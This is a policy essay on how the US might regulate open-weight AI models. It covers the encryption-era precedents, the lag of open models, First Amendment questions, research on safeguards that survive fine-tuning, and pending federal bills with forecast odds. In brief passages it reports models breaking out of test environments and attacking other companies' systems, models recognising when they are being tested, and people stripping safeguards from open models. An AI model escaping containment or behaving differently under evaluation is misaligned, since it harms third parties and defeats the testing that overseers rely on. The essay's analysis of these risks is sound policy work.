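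The more careful critics accepted that today's line is fairly clear, but worried that chipmakers would design products just below any limit, that these would become the cheapest legal way to train AI, and that regulators would then widen the rule to cover them. Something similar has already happened with export limits. After the 2022 limits, Nvidia sold China modified chips that stayed within them, and the tighter 2023 rule that followed covered the RTX 4090, a gaming card, though only for one export market.

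Plan A's supporters also concede that limits may later extend to consumer hardware. According to the plan, as quoted by one commenter, if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its present level, governments might need to cap it or have consumer chips redesigned so that they couldn't train AI. What the hobbyists fear is therefore a possibility under the plan. One hobbyist would accept limits only on hardware too powerful to run at home, with a threshold that rises as chips improve. That would protect home users, but it would also allow whatever the improved chips could do.

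Redesigning home chips has been tried once on a small scale. In 2021 Nvidia designed a new gaming card, the RTX 3060, to detect the calculations used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and run them at half speed, because miners were buying up cards that gamers wanted. Weeks later Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit, and by May 2022 a mining company had found a way to bypass it completely. AI would be harder to single out than mining, because games now use small AI models to sharpen their pictures.

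Gamers could welcome the mining limit because it promised them cheaper cards. A limit on AI would take away something their own machines could do in exchange for safety benefits they would share with the public. Few of the accepted limits in copiers, televisions or PCs required that trade. Secure Boot, the closest of these in design, remained on PCs with an option to turn it off, but a limit meant to stop determined people couldn't include that option.

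## How far does the encryption precedent apply to open-weight models?

Chip rules can't control a model that people have already downloaded, so a government worried about such models would have to restrict their publication or use. Opponents of such restrictions usually cite the encryption disputes of the 1990s. In June 2026 EFF wrote that limits on access to AI models "implicate the same constitutional and speech concerns" as the old limits on encryption. The comparison rests on several claims, some much stronger than others.

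### Copies that nobody can recall

A published encryption program and a published model are both files, and their publishers can't get the copies back. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't have done that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses the two cases to show why open models are harder to manage.

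Like encryption software in the 1990s, a model cannot be recalled once its files are released, but this matters more for a model. When a flaw is found in an encryption program, its users want the corrected version because the flaw exposes them, whereas someone who downloaded a model to do harm has no reason to switch to a safer one. The US government may have wished that PGP had never spread, but its developer, Philip Zimmermann, had no reason to recall it.

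### How far behind are open models?

Critics of the export rules pointed out that buyers could get encryption from foreign companies instead, and by 1999 those companies' products were about as good as American ones. Open-weight models have come close to the leading closed models but have not quite matched them, and most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

The measurements below come from the research group Epoch AI, including its *Open-weight models*, and from two government testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Digital Watch reports CAISI's result in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

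| Who measured | Date | What they measured | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability, average | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, in Digital Watch | May 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
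| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The British figure comes from 70 tests of narrow hacking skills. GLM-5.2 performed most like a closed model released 4.3 months earlier, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The lag was somewhat longer on exercises requiring many steps in a simulated network.

A single estimate of how many months open models trail closed ones can hide large differences between skills. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one set of coding tests when it appeared in July. But Chinese open models were still well behind the leading American systems in hacking, according to The Decoder's report on tests by the American and British institutes. Similarly, Fortune (2026) noted that GLM-5.2 could find many of the same software flaws as Mythos, but that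 Mythos stood out for combining flaws into working attacks by itself.

The foreign-availability argument is nearly as strong as it was in 1999 for abilities that closed models have had for a year. It is weaker for the newest abilities, because keeping the models that have them closed would delay their spread by several months. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), a law firm's commentary, argues that closed weights may buy time without changing the long-term outcome. That is probably right, but the encryption controls also achieved mostly delay, and the intelligence agencies thought it worth having.

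### When attackers and defenders have the same tool

The comparison with encryption holds for hacking in one respect, because security workers need the tools that criminals use. According to Mishcon de Reya, commercial models regularly refuse to help with authorised security testing, even when the tester has written permission, so open models run locally are the only reliable option. The firm recommends treating AI as cryptographers treat an algorithm, by assuming that the attacker has it and building systems that stay secure anyway.

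The advice is sensible, but the analogy omits the secret key. Someone who uses 128-bit encryption can give the program to her enemies, because they would still need her key and could never try every possible one. An AI model gives its owner no such advantage over another person with the same model, so the outcome between them depends on whether attacks or repairs are faster.

Encryption can at worst hide a crime, but a capable model can help someone commit one, sometimes by producing the harmful material itself. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

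Biology may be the worst case. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, although some owners will never install it. A vaccine takes far longer, which is why Dario Amodei worries that biology will favour attackers. In his July statement for Anthropic, he cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. Regulators approved the first of those vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was far faster than for any earlier vaccine, but most of the world waited much longer for a dose.

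The lag between open and closed models is shorter than that. If a closed model gained the ability to help make a pandemic virus and its developer warned governments the same day, an open model might have the same ability four to eight months later, before any vaccine existed. Defenders might not know which virus to prepare for, whereas a company that receives a bug report knows what to fix.

There are good objections to this. Making a biological weapon takes laboratory skill, equipment and materials as well as knowledge, and most tests of models measure only the knowledge. A model also adds little risk if it repeats what anyone can easily find elsewhere. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call the risk a model adds its "marginal risk", and criticise most evaluations for still not measuring it systematically. Companies that sell synthetic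 DNA can also check what their customers order, so vaccines aren't the only defence.

These objections make the danger uncertain, but they don't show that it is small. The encryption dispute is no guide here, because nobody at the time feared that one published program could start an epidemic.

### Whether weights are speech

Courts in the 1990s accepted that source code can be speech but never settled how much protection it gets. No court appears to have decided whether model weights are speech. In 2024 the Commerce Department asked for comments on open models, and the Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict their publication and use. Another comment, led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, warned that export controls on weights might unconstitutionally hinder scientific discussion.

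Opponents of California's SB 1047 made two First Amendment arguments, which Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* describes and finds weak. The first is that model weights are a kind of code, and therefore speech. The second is that a model's answers are speech, so forbidding a release because of what the model might write restricts speech.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein makes the fullest case against the first theory in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). He returns to the *Bernstein* opinion, which the court later withdrew. The judges protected source code because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. They expressly left out object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs. Weights are more like object code. Anyone who knows a little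 programming can read a toy model's source code, but even an expert learns nothing from reading its weights.

Rozenshtein also borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make padlocks speech. If everything that conveys information about itself were speech, the First Amendment would cover all conduct. In *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) also classify sharing weights as conduct, although they accept that people may have a right to receive what a model writes.

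One reply is that scientific data can be just as unreadable. Raw seismograph output is hard to read, but a ban on publishing it would be alarming. Rozenshtein answers that people mostly use weights to run the model, not as a description of anything. That is true, but some researchers study the weights as scientific objects to find out how a model works, which closed models don't let outsiders do. A court would probably still look at the main use, and Rozenshtein has the stronger argument on that point.

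He allows some exceptions. Even if a video game's machine code isn't speech, the government couldn't ban the game on that ground alone, because players have rights too. People who need the weights to use a model might have a similar claim. Another possible exception is publishing weights as a protest against regulation.

Courts might accept that model weights are speech and still allow restrictions on them. In 2001, a federal appeals court accepted that the source code of DeCSS, a DVD-unlocking program, was speech. It still upheld an order against distributing the code, because the order targeted what the program did and restricted expression only incidentally. A government that banned a model for its ability to design viruses would make the same argument.

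Ordinary export law may protect open models better than the Constitution does. According to Harvard Law Review, the export regulations exempt software that has been widely disseminated. The law behind many American sanctions similarly exempts "informational materials", and a company invoked that exemption when it sued over the Fable order in June. In January 2025 the Biden administration created a control category for weights that excluded published ones, and the Trump administration rescinded the rule that May. But these protections are easier to remove than a constitutional right. Officials wrote special export rules for encryption in 1996 and could presumably do the same for weights.

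### How many publishers there are to regulate

Daniel Bernstein was a graduate student when he wrote Snuffle, and Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP without a large company behind him. Training a model near the frontier, however, takes thousands of advanced chips, and SB 1047 wouldn't have covered a model that cost less than $100 million in computing. So few organizations publish such models that officials could list them on one page.

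This difference is smaller than it looks, since the export controls also worked mainly by binding a few large companies. But a lone programmer can no longer easily replace what such companies withhold. He can still modify a model that somebody else has published, and Casper and colleagues report that people have already altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. A rule would therefore have to bind only a few people before a model's release but an unlimited number afterwards.

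Having few publishers doesn't help a government that can't reach them, and many of the important ones are in China. But at least one of those, Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models, has accepted that some models need testing before release. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues published a framework written jointly for Z.ai and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation. It recommends judging an open model by the worst a capable team could make it do by altering it. It also recommends a lower limit for dangerous abilities than for a closed model, because the publisher can't monitor users after release. Under the framework, the developer should suspend the release of a model that crosses a red line.

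Z.ai applied part of this approach to GLM-5.3. It first gave the model to vetted security partners, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights after its safety evaluations. But Z.ai helped write the rules, and nobody outside the company can make it follow them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also leaves out the risk that a model escapes human control, because its contributors see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that risk.

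Having few publishers helps only if nearly all of them cooperate. *Beyond the binary*, a July 2025 report from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, found testing very uneven. Anthropic had flagged its closed Opus 4 as potentially increasing the risk from weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek's open R1 had overtaken Opus 4 on general benchmarks, with far fewer precautions. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons knowledge, so R1 wasn't necessarily dangerous, but nobody was required to check before DeepSeek published it.

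### What testing leaves in the product

Key escrow made the security of every protected telephone call depend on a store of keys that a thief could raid. Pre-release testing adds no new weakness to a model that passes, because the file is the same one the developer would have published without the test.

Testing has other drawbacks. It takes time, and the testers need access to the unreleased weights, which somebody might steal. A theft would matter a great deal if the model failed the tests, but little if it passed, since anyone could soon download it. The tests may also be wrong. Tse and colleagues note that leading models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and that testing a model as released is little help in predicting what others could turn it into.

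The legal comparison with the 1990s is stronger, though, when testing is mandatory. A developer who must pass an official test before publishing needs the government's permission to publish, which is what Bernstein complained about. The test could be a prior restraint if weights are speech; otherwise the problem mostly disappears. A legislature could reduce the risk by writing clear standards, a firm deadline and judicial review into the law, since the *Bernstein* judges objected to the lack of these.

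### Whether safeguards can survive publication

Testing would stop fewer releases if developers could give open models lasting safeguards. The usual safeguards, which developers add at the end of training, don't last. Casper and colleagues think no safeguard can survive unlimited further training. The realistic aim is to make removal so laborious that few people manage it. They list 16 unsolved technical problems, but work in 2025 and 2026 made progress on the central one by changing the model's initial training.

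The simplest method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. Their strict filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology, about 8% of the documents. A less strict version used a small classifier to recheck some of them. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

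O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models' dangerous knowledge indirectly, using harmless questions on related material. On the harder form of the test, the filtered models did no better than guessing, and they did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They still resisted relearning that knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of biology text. The best post-training safeguards had lasted less than a tenth as long.

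O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Ten thousand training steps isn't much, and someone able to do that many could do more for little extra money. Good training material may be the bottleneck, though. The harmless set they used cost over $200,000 to develop, along with its test questions, and a truly dangerous one should be harder to assemble. Their models were also weaker than other open models of the same size. A filtered model can still use dangerous information if somebody supplies it, although that person would then already have the information. None of the defences they tried, alone or combined, withstood every attack.

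In later results, filtering seems to work for broad fields of knowledge but works badly for behaviour, such as producing abusive text, which takes no special knowledge. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, found that a model trained without any unsafe pictures still produced them 16.6% of the time, and 25.3% of the time after further training on entirely safe pictures. Casper and colleagues also cite a study in which filtering did little for gpt-oss, and attribute this to differences in how developers filter. They add that developers rarely publish enough detail for a proper comparison.

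Filtering whole documents out of training data discards useful text, so *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead. In tests on models with up to 1.8 billion weights, filtering weakened the unwanted ability more in the larger models. That is encouraging, because the models that worry governments are hundreds of times larger than those tested.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained models against the unwanted subject, using medicine as a harmless substitute. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting a sample of the removed documents. They then measured how much medical text each model had to be trained on before it could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model.

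| Size of model | Filtering only | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million weights | 130,000 tokens | 390,000 tokens | 3 |
| 521 million weights | 120,000 tokens | 1.58 million tokens | 14 |
| 1.03 billion weights | 100,000 tokens | 2.09 million tokens | 20 |

The ratio grows quickly with size, which is the best result here. The amounts are still tiny, since 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the largest model's original training data. The method also did some damage to the models' knowledge of biology, the nearest subject they were meant to keep.

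Filtering alone lasted for only 100,000 tokens in this study, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The numbers aren't directly comparable because the studies used different subjects and measures. Glarou and Jaggi tracked how well a model predicted medical articles, while O'Brien and colleagues mainly tested whether it could answer questions. Still, quoting 300 million as the general strength of filtering is incomplete without the other result.

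Modular training is meant to preserve specialised knowledge in a removable part of the model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026), a collaboration between AE Studio and Anthropic, describes a model with a large shared core and a small module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text about virology always trained the virology module but changed the core only about half the time, so most of the specialised knowledge ended up in the module. A developer could keep that module for trusted laboratories and delete it from the public version.

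With 800 million weights, the modular model kept the wanted subjects and lost the others about as well as separately filtered models did, and it needed one training run instead of five. It also coped better when Roland and colleagues labelled only half the text. Measured by training time, filtering left the model with 85% of an ordinary model's progress on the subjects it was supposed to lose, while the modular method left 60%. The results held in models of up to 5 billion weights.

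The modular models resisted relearning the hazardous knowledge better than a model that had it removed after training, but the test used only about half a million tokens of further training. Roland and colleagues expect more determined attackers to recover some of the knowledge. They haven't tried the method on models as large as the leading ones, or checked what happens when a developer later turns the model into a chatbot. Amodei cited this work as a promising way to make open models safer, but Anthropic has not used it in any of its products and isn't sure whether it will. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Its method moves the hazardous knowledge into a few groups of weights and deletes them before release.

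All these studies concern language or images, while some of the most relevant models in biology work directly on genes and proteins. Developers already filter the training data for these models, leaving out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from Evo 2's and many viral proteins from ESM3-open's. Researchers have since improved some of Evo 2's sensitive abilities through further training, but nobody knows how capable an unfiltered Evo 2 would have been. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing protein models of several sizes trained with different amounts of filtering, and measures how much computing it takes to recover the lost abilities.

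Filtering and modular training work best on subjects that most customers don't need. Few people outside laboratories need a model that knows how to alter a virus. Hacking skills are much harder to remove, because finding a flaw, fixing it and writing ordinary software draw on the same knowledge, and programming is a major use of these models. Roland and colleagues deleted a cybersecurity module that had learned from research papers, but this doesn't show that a model skilled at programming could no longer attack software. Lasting safeguards are therefore more likely in biology, where defence is slowest, than in hacking, where defenders most want open models.

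## Which safety requirements on open models and local inference are likely to be accepted?

Congress is considering bills to regulate advanced AI without waiting for safeguards that still work after a model is published. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious ones in early December. None is law yet, but each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of the most advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

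So that predictions can be tested, a requirement counts as accepted here if, on December 31, 2028, a US federal or state statute or regulation imposes it on developers who publish model weights for anyone to download.

Any single federal bill has poor odds. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that don't pass by early January will lapse with this Congress and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control Congress, but President Trump can veto bills until January 2029, so a state law may be easier to pass.

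### Three federal bills

| | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who evaluates the model | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government staff working inside the company |
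| When the developer may release it | Unless the government blocks it; there is no binding federal standard | After official approval | If it meets federal standards and the Commerce Secretary doesn't block it |

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released its text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, gives their reasons, including Jacobs' complaint about companies whose models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Her complaint describes closed models controlled by their developers, and the statement doesn't mention open weights.

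The July version of the FRONTIER Act does cover open models. Trahan wrote it with the Republican Jay Obernolte, who hasn't formally joined the revision. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts making a model available for others to copy and modify as deploying it, and this includes publishing the weights. If a company already sells a model as a service, releasing its weights may count as a "substantial modification", which requires a new risk assessment. The duty to guard weights against theft covers only "nonpublic" ones, so the drafters evidently expected some developers to keep publishing theirs.

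The July text covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Only a company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety plan and hire an independent auditor every year. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need an assessment by a government-licensed verifier. None of these requirements would apply to EleutherAI or to a volunteer who fine-tuned a covered model at home. A start-up with an excellent open model and modest sales would not need the licensed verifier's assessment.

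The bill would also weaken one of the oldest arguments against such rules. It excludes the risk from information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere, but another general-purpose AI model doesn't count as a source. An American publisher therefore couldn't easily defend a release by showing that a Chinese model gives the same answers. Another clause covers help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available", so the publisher's lawyers could argue that help from a freely downloadable model falls outside it.

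The regulator could raise the bill's thresholds but never lower them, which should reassure hobbyists who fear that a limit on large companies will one day reach their own machines. But as training becomes more efficient, more capable models will fall below a threshold that can't be lowered. The law could soon exempt developers who publish a year or two behind the frontier, even if their models are as capable as those it once covered.

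State law is a further difficulty for publishers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the first draft, in June, proposed to override state AI laws for three years, and that a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) called that draft the best federal framework so far but judged that the override made it harmful on balance. The July version overrode only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported it. None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws.

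A company with a closed model can refuse customers in a state whose law it can't meet, but a developer that publishes its model's weights has no practical way to keep them out of a state such as Illinois. Open-weight developers should therefore want a federal law that overrides state laws more than anyone else does. If their trade groups don't campaign for one in 2027, this reading of their interests is wrong.

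### Seven requirements and their chances

The percentages in the table are rough judgments from a small number of cases.

| Requirement | Who pays | Can a publisher of weights comply? | Likely opponents | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Large developers, slightly | Yes | Some trade associations | 95% |
| Pre-release testing | Large developers | Yes, if the model passes | Investors, some open-weight companies | 50% |
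| Licence before release | Large developers, and customers who wait | Yes, but officials control the timing | Most of the July letter's signatories, civil-liberties groups | 15% |
| Liability for derivative models | Publishers with money | No | Nearly all publishers, universities, start-ups | 5% |
| Durable safeguards | Publishers | Not in general; partly in biology | Nearly all publishers, security companies | 5%, or 25% for filtering biological data only |
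| Duties on sites that host models | Hugging Face, GitHub and similar sites | Yes for removal on notice, hardly for screening | Hosts, open-source groups | 40% for removal, 5% for screening |
| Checks on the user's device | Every computer owner | Makers could, volunteer systems couldn't | Almost everybody | Under 2% |

### Plans and tests

California's SB 53 already requires safety plans, so predicting that they will be accepted mostly means predicting that the requirement will stay in place. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that legislators in California, New York and Michigan had moved towards transparency and away from liability, partly because of the fight over SB 1047. CSIS sees a consensus emerging, in the United States and abroad, on publishing such plans.

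The prediction could fail if Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a September draft that would override state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies. Negotiators would have trouble winning support for an override that offered nothing in return. A published plan can make a promise enforceable, such as a promise not to publish weights above some level of ability, but it doesn't stop a dangerous release.

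Pre-release testing has more support than it had in 2024, including from some companies that would be subject to it. In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules, including independent assessment and "pre-deployment evaluation gates" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). OpenAI had also signed the July letter defending open weights, which was vague enough about evaluation to be consistent with this request. The White House's SI Force has given developers of frontier models until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, as Hashim and colleagues report.

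A company's support for testing in general is a poor predictor of whether it will support a particular bill. Anthropic has argued for mandatory testing of both open and closed models, but the draft bill it circulated in Congress was much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought the draft might even make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now.

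A publisher can comply with a testing requirement because it still has the only copy of the model when the test takes place. But testers have reason to be stricter with a model that nobody can recall. Under the July FRONTIER text, a licensed verifier can also lose its licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had pointed out the fault and the developer ignored it. Verifiers who can't predict what strangers will do with a model may therefore prefer to fail it.

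However, the July text's test for a model is whether its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Wider access and customer control, which the signatories of the July letter stressed, would count as benefits. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, praised the bill for relying on competing verifiers instead of rules fixed in law. But competition can also reward the least demanding verifier, which is presumably why the drafters made licences revocable.

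With thresholds like those in the July text, opposition should come mainly from investors and a few large publishers. Volunteers, hospitals and universities would have little to fear for their own work. Mozilla and EleutherAI are harder to predict, since part of their reason for opposing SB 1047 was to keep companies like Meta publishing large models. They would probably accept a duty to test and report, but resist a rule that lets an official stop a release. If they campaigned even against a duty to report results, that would be evidence that commitment to openness explains these coalitions more, and bad drafting less, than it now appears.

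The estimate is no higher than 50% mainly because of the President. His June order ruled out compulsory preclearance, and officials later exempted American open models from the voluntary review. But his administration has been willing to force models offline, so its stated principles are a poor guide to what it will do. A state could act first, but New York considered outside evaluation and dropped it.

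### A licence before release

Testing and licensing differ most when the regulator doesn't act on a model. Suppose developers submit 30 models a year and an agency has enough staff to review 20. If developers can release any model the agency hasn't blocked, the other ten come out anyway. If each model needs a licence, those ten wait, and the queue grows by ten every year.

An open-weight developer would probably do worst in that approval queue. A regulator can approve a closed model provisionally and withdraw the licence if something goes wrong, but published weights can't in practice be recalled, so a cautious official would sensibly take longer to approve them. Each month of waiting also costs the publisher more if its model's main selling point is being nearly as good as the latest closed model at a lower price.

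Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise how the Trump administration already treats advanced models. For OpenAI and Anthropic, which have had models delayed or withdrawn on short notice, a licence with fixed criteria and a deadline might be an improvement. CSIS notes that OpenAI advocated licensing a few years ago. Publishers of open weights have no such reason to accept a licence, because they would give up an exemption.

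Civil-liberties groups did not sign the July letter, but they would very likely join a campaign against licensing, because it would impose official permission before publication, the requirement Daniel Bernstein sued over. That would unite the companies with people who have no commercial interest, as in the 1990s. Support in Congress is real but so far untested. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported in September that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing their leaders for a vote on their AI bill. An earlier proposal of theirs, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), was framed as a testing programme that would give Congress evidence for later rules. Legislators will probably find it easier to vote for collecting evidence than for licensing.

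The 15% prediction would look too low if Microsoft or Meta, which both signed the July letter, supported a licensing bill.

### Liability and the case for a safe harbour

Open-weight developers said they couldn't comply with the part of SB 1047 that made them liable for other people's modifications. But liability in general is popular again. In October, one House Democrat floated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The SAFE draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

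A rule like SAFE's fits the Hugging Face breach well, because OpenAI was running the models when they attacked a third party without being told to. But it fits downloaded models badly. Suppose a shipping company downloads an American model, fine-tunes it on its own records and lets it manage orders, and the model breaks into a supplier's system. The publisher never saw the fine-tuning, or the instructions and permissions the company gave the model.

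If the publisher had to pay, its lawyers might well advise against publishing any model capable enough to act on its own. That is the best argument that SAFE would end American releases of the strongest open weights. Federal safety standards could also end these releases if they required a developer to be able to monitor or stop a model after release.

A court needn't read the rule so broadly, however. Someone who modifies a model may legally become its developer, and an attack that a criminal intended may not count as an "unintended" action. Publishers could also reduce the risk by testing how their models behave when unsupervised. The sponsors say they are still seeking comments, and a sentence assigning responsibility to whoever last altered or operated the model would remove most of the objection. If they refuse to add one, open-weight companies will have good reason to treat the bill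 as an attack on publishing.

Strict liability would also affect publishers unequally. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to $1 billion in damage. A very large company that publishes it faces an expected cost of $1 million a year. A start-up with $100 million in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected cost for publishing the same file is $100,000 a year. A Chinese developer with no American assets might pay nothing. Because of this, which economists call the judgment-proof problem, liability would cost the most for the companies that can best afford to test.

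A safe harbour clause protects people from liability if they meet stated conditions. Internet companies got one in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, one of the concessions that let the rest of the law pass. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour for open weights. The free-market think tank starts from the observation that Chinese laboratories have become the default source of open models worldwide.

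Congress could promise that a publisher who passes an independent test and reports the results won't be liable for what others later do with the weights. This would combine requirements that have very different chances of being accepted on their own, and it would give developers a reason to want the test. Safety advocates would reasonably worry that publishers would have little incentive to do more than the minimum, and that some victims would have no one left to sue but an anonymous criminal. They might still accept the trade, because a failed test can stop the release of weights that a lawsuit couldn't recall.

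The 5% in the table is for a law that makes publishers liable for strangers' modifications, with no exemption or safe harbour for published weights. If Congress passes any general liability law for AI developers by the end of 2028, there is perhaps a 75% chance that it will include one. The age-signal laws in California and Colorado gained their open-source exemptions in a similar way.

### Safeguards that last

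No developer can promise that a published model will keep refusing dangerous requests after unlimited further training, so a law that demanded this would in effect ban publication. It would unite publishers against it with security companies that want models they can adapt and researchers who remove safeguards to study them. Even a legislator who wanted a ban would do better to propose one openly, since opponents could easily argue that a disguised ban showed incompetence.

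A requirement to leave certain material out of the training data would probably meet little opposition, as with banknote detection. The developer can filter the data cheaply before release, and an auditor can check this from records. Mainly biologists would lose something useful, and a developer could give them supervised access to an unfiltered model.

A filtering requirement still has only a 25% chance of acceptance, because the evidence comes from small models. Companies may also adopt filtering before any legislature requires it. A verifier could ask for it under a law like the July FRONTIER Act, which leaves the choice of methods largely to developers and their assessors. That would protect people about as well as a separate mandate, but it wouldn't count as acceptance under the test used here.

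The prediction for hacking is much firmer, because programmers need the same skills. The security companies that signed the July letter would fight any requirement to remove those skills from open models, and they could cite the Hugging Face breach as an example.

### Sites that host models

Hosting sites are easy to find, and a rule for them doesn't restrict what people do on their own computers. Requiring a site to remove a particular model after an official notice would add little to its work. Hugging Face and GitHub already delete files for other reasons, and American hosts have handled copyright takedown notices since 1998.

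Sites would have difficulty recognising copies of a model. A hash, a short number calculated from a file, identifies only that exact file, so changing one weight produces a new hash. Converting the weights from 16 bits to 4 bits, which thousands of ordinary users do to save memory, changes nearly all of them. A site would have to compare the structure and values of the weights, or rely on uploaders to name the model they started from, as many do. Removal on notice would therefore mainly stop honest or careless uploaders.

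Screening every upload would be far more expensive. If a site receives 2,000 models a day, a basic automatic test at $10 each would cost $7.3 million a year. A serious test, in which somebody tries to fine-tune each model into something dangerous, might cost $1,000 per model, or $730 million a year. Large cloud companies could afford the basic test, but a volunteer project that hosts its own files could afford neither and would probably move abroad or stop.

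GitHub argued in the age-signal debate that code-hosting sites pose little risk. That argument wouldn't work for a model that helps people make weapons, because the file itself is dangerous. Hosts will therefore probably accept a narrow duty to remove named files and fight any duty to look for them. This prediction would be wrong about Hugging Face or Microsoft if either endorsed general screening by 2028. If officials could order removals without a judge's approval, civil-liberties groups would join the opposition, because a mistaken order could remove lawful research.

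### Checks on the user's own machine

A rule could instead require computers to block certain models, which would mean supervising the whole machine. The software would have to recognise particular weights, and anyone could avoid detection by altering them slightly. A stricter version would allow only signed models, which would stop people from running models they had trained themselves.

The burden would fall on every computer owner, including those who never use AI. Linux distributions couldn't comply, for the same reason they couldn't enforce a question about age. Chipmakers, game companies, universities, hospitals and conservative legislators in states that want a right to compute would all have reasons to object. The CBDTPA of 2002 had nearly the same reach and died in the committee its sponsor chaired. None of the three federal bills is known to propose anything like it.

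Voluntary blocking is more plausible. Microsoft could add a particular model to the list of files that its antivirus software removes, much as Jonathan Zittrain imagined for the DVD program DeCSS in 2006. Most users would never notice. Owners who objected could switch the software off, which would probably keep opposition small, as the same option did with Secure Boot on PCs. There may be a 15% chance that a major operating-system company blocks some open model this way by the end of 2028, but it would do so by choice or after a quiet request, not because a law required it.

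### What opinion polls can and can't predict

A poll for *Transformer*, which Hashim edits, found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. This helps explain why the bills have become stronger. The SAFE draft would even let officials require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

Public support for an AI slowdown raises the chances of rules on large developers but has little bearing on rules for home computers. A voter can want OpenAI and Google to go more slowly and still object to an official deciding what runs on her laptop. Most Americans opposed the Clipper chip, which concerned their own telephones. Poll results on open models would probably differ greatly depending on whether the question called them free software or AI that nobody can switch off.

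### What could break the pattern

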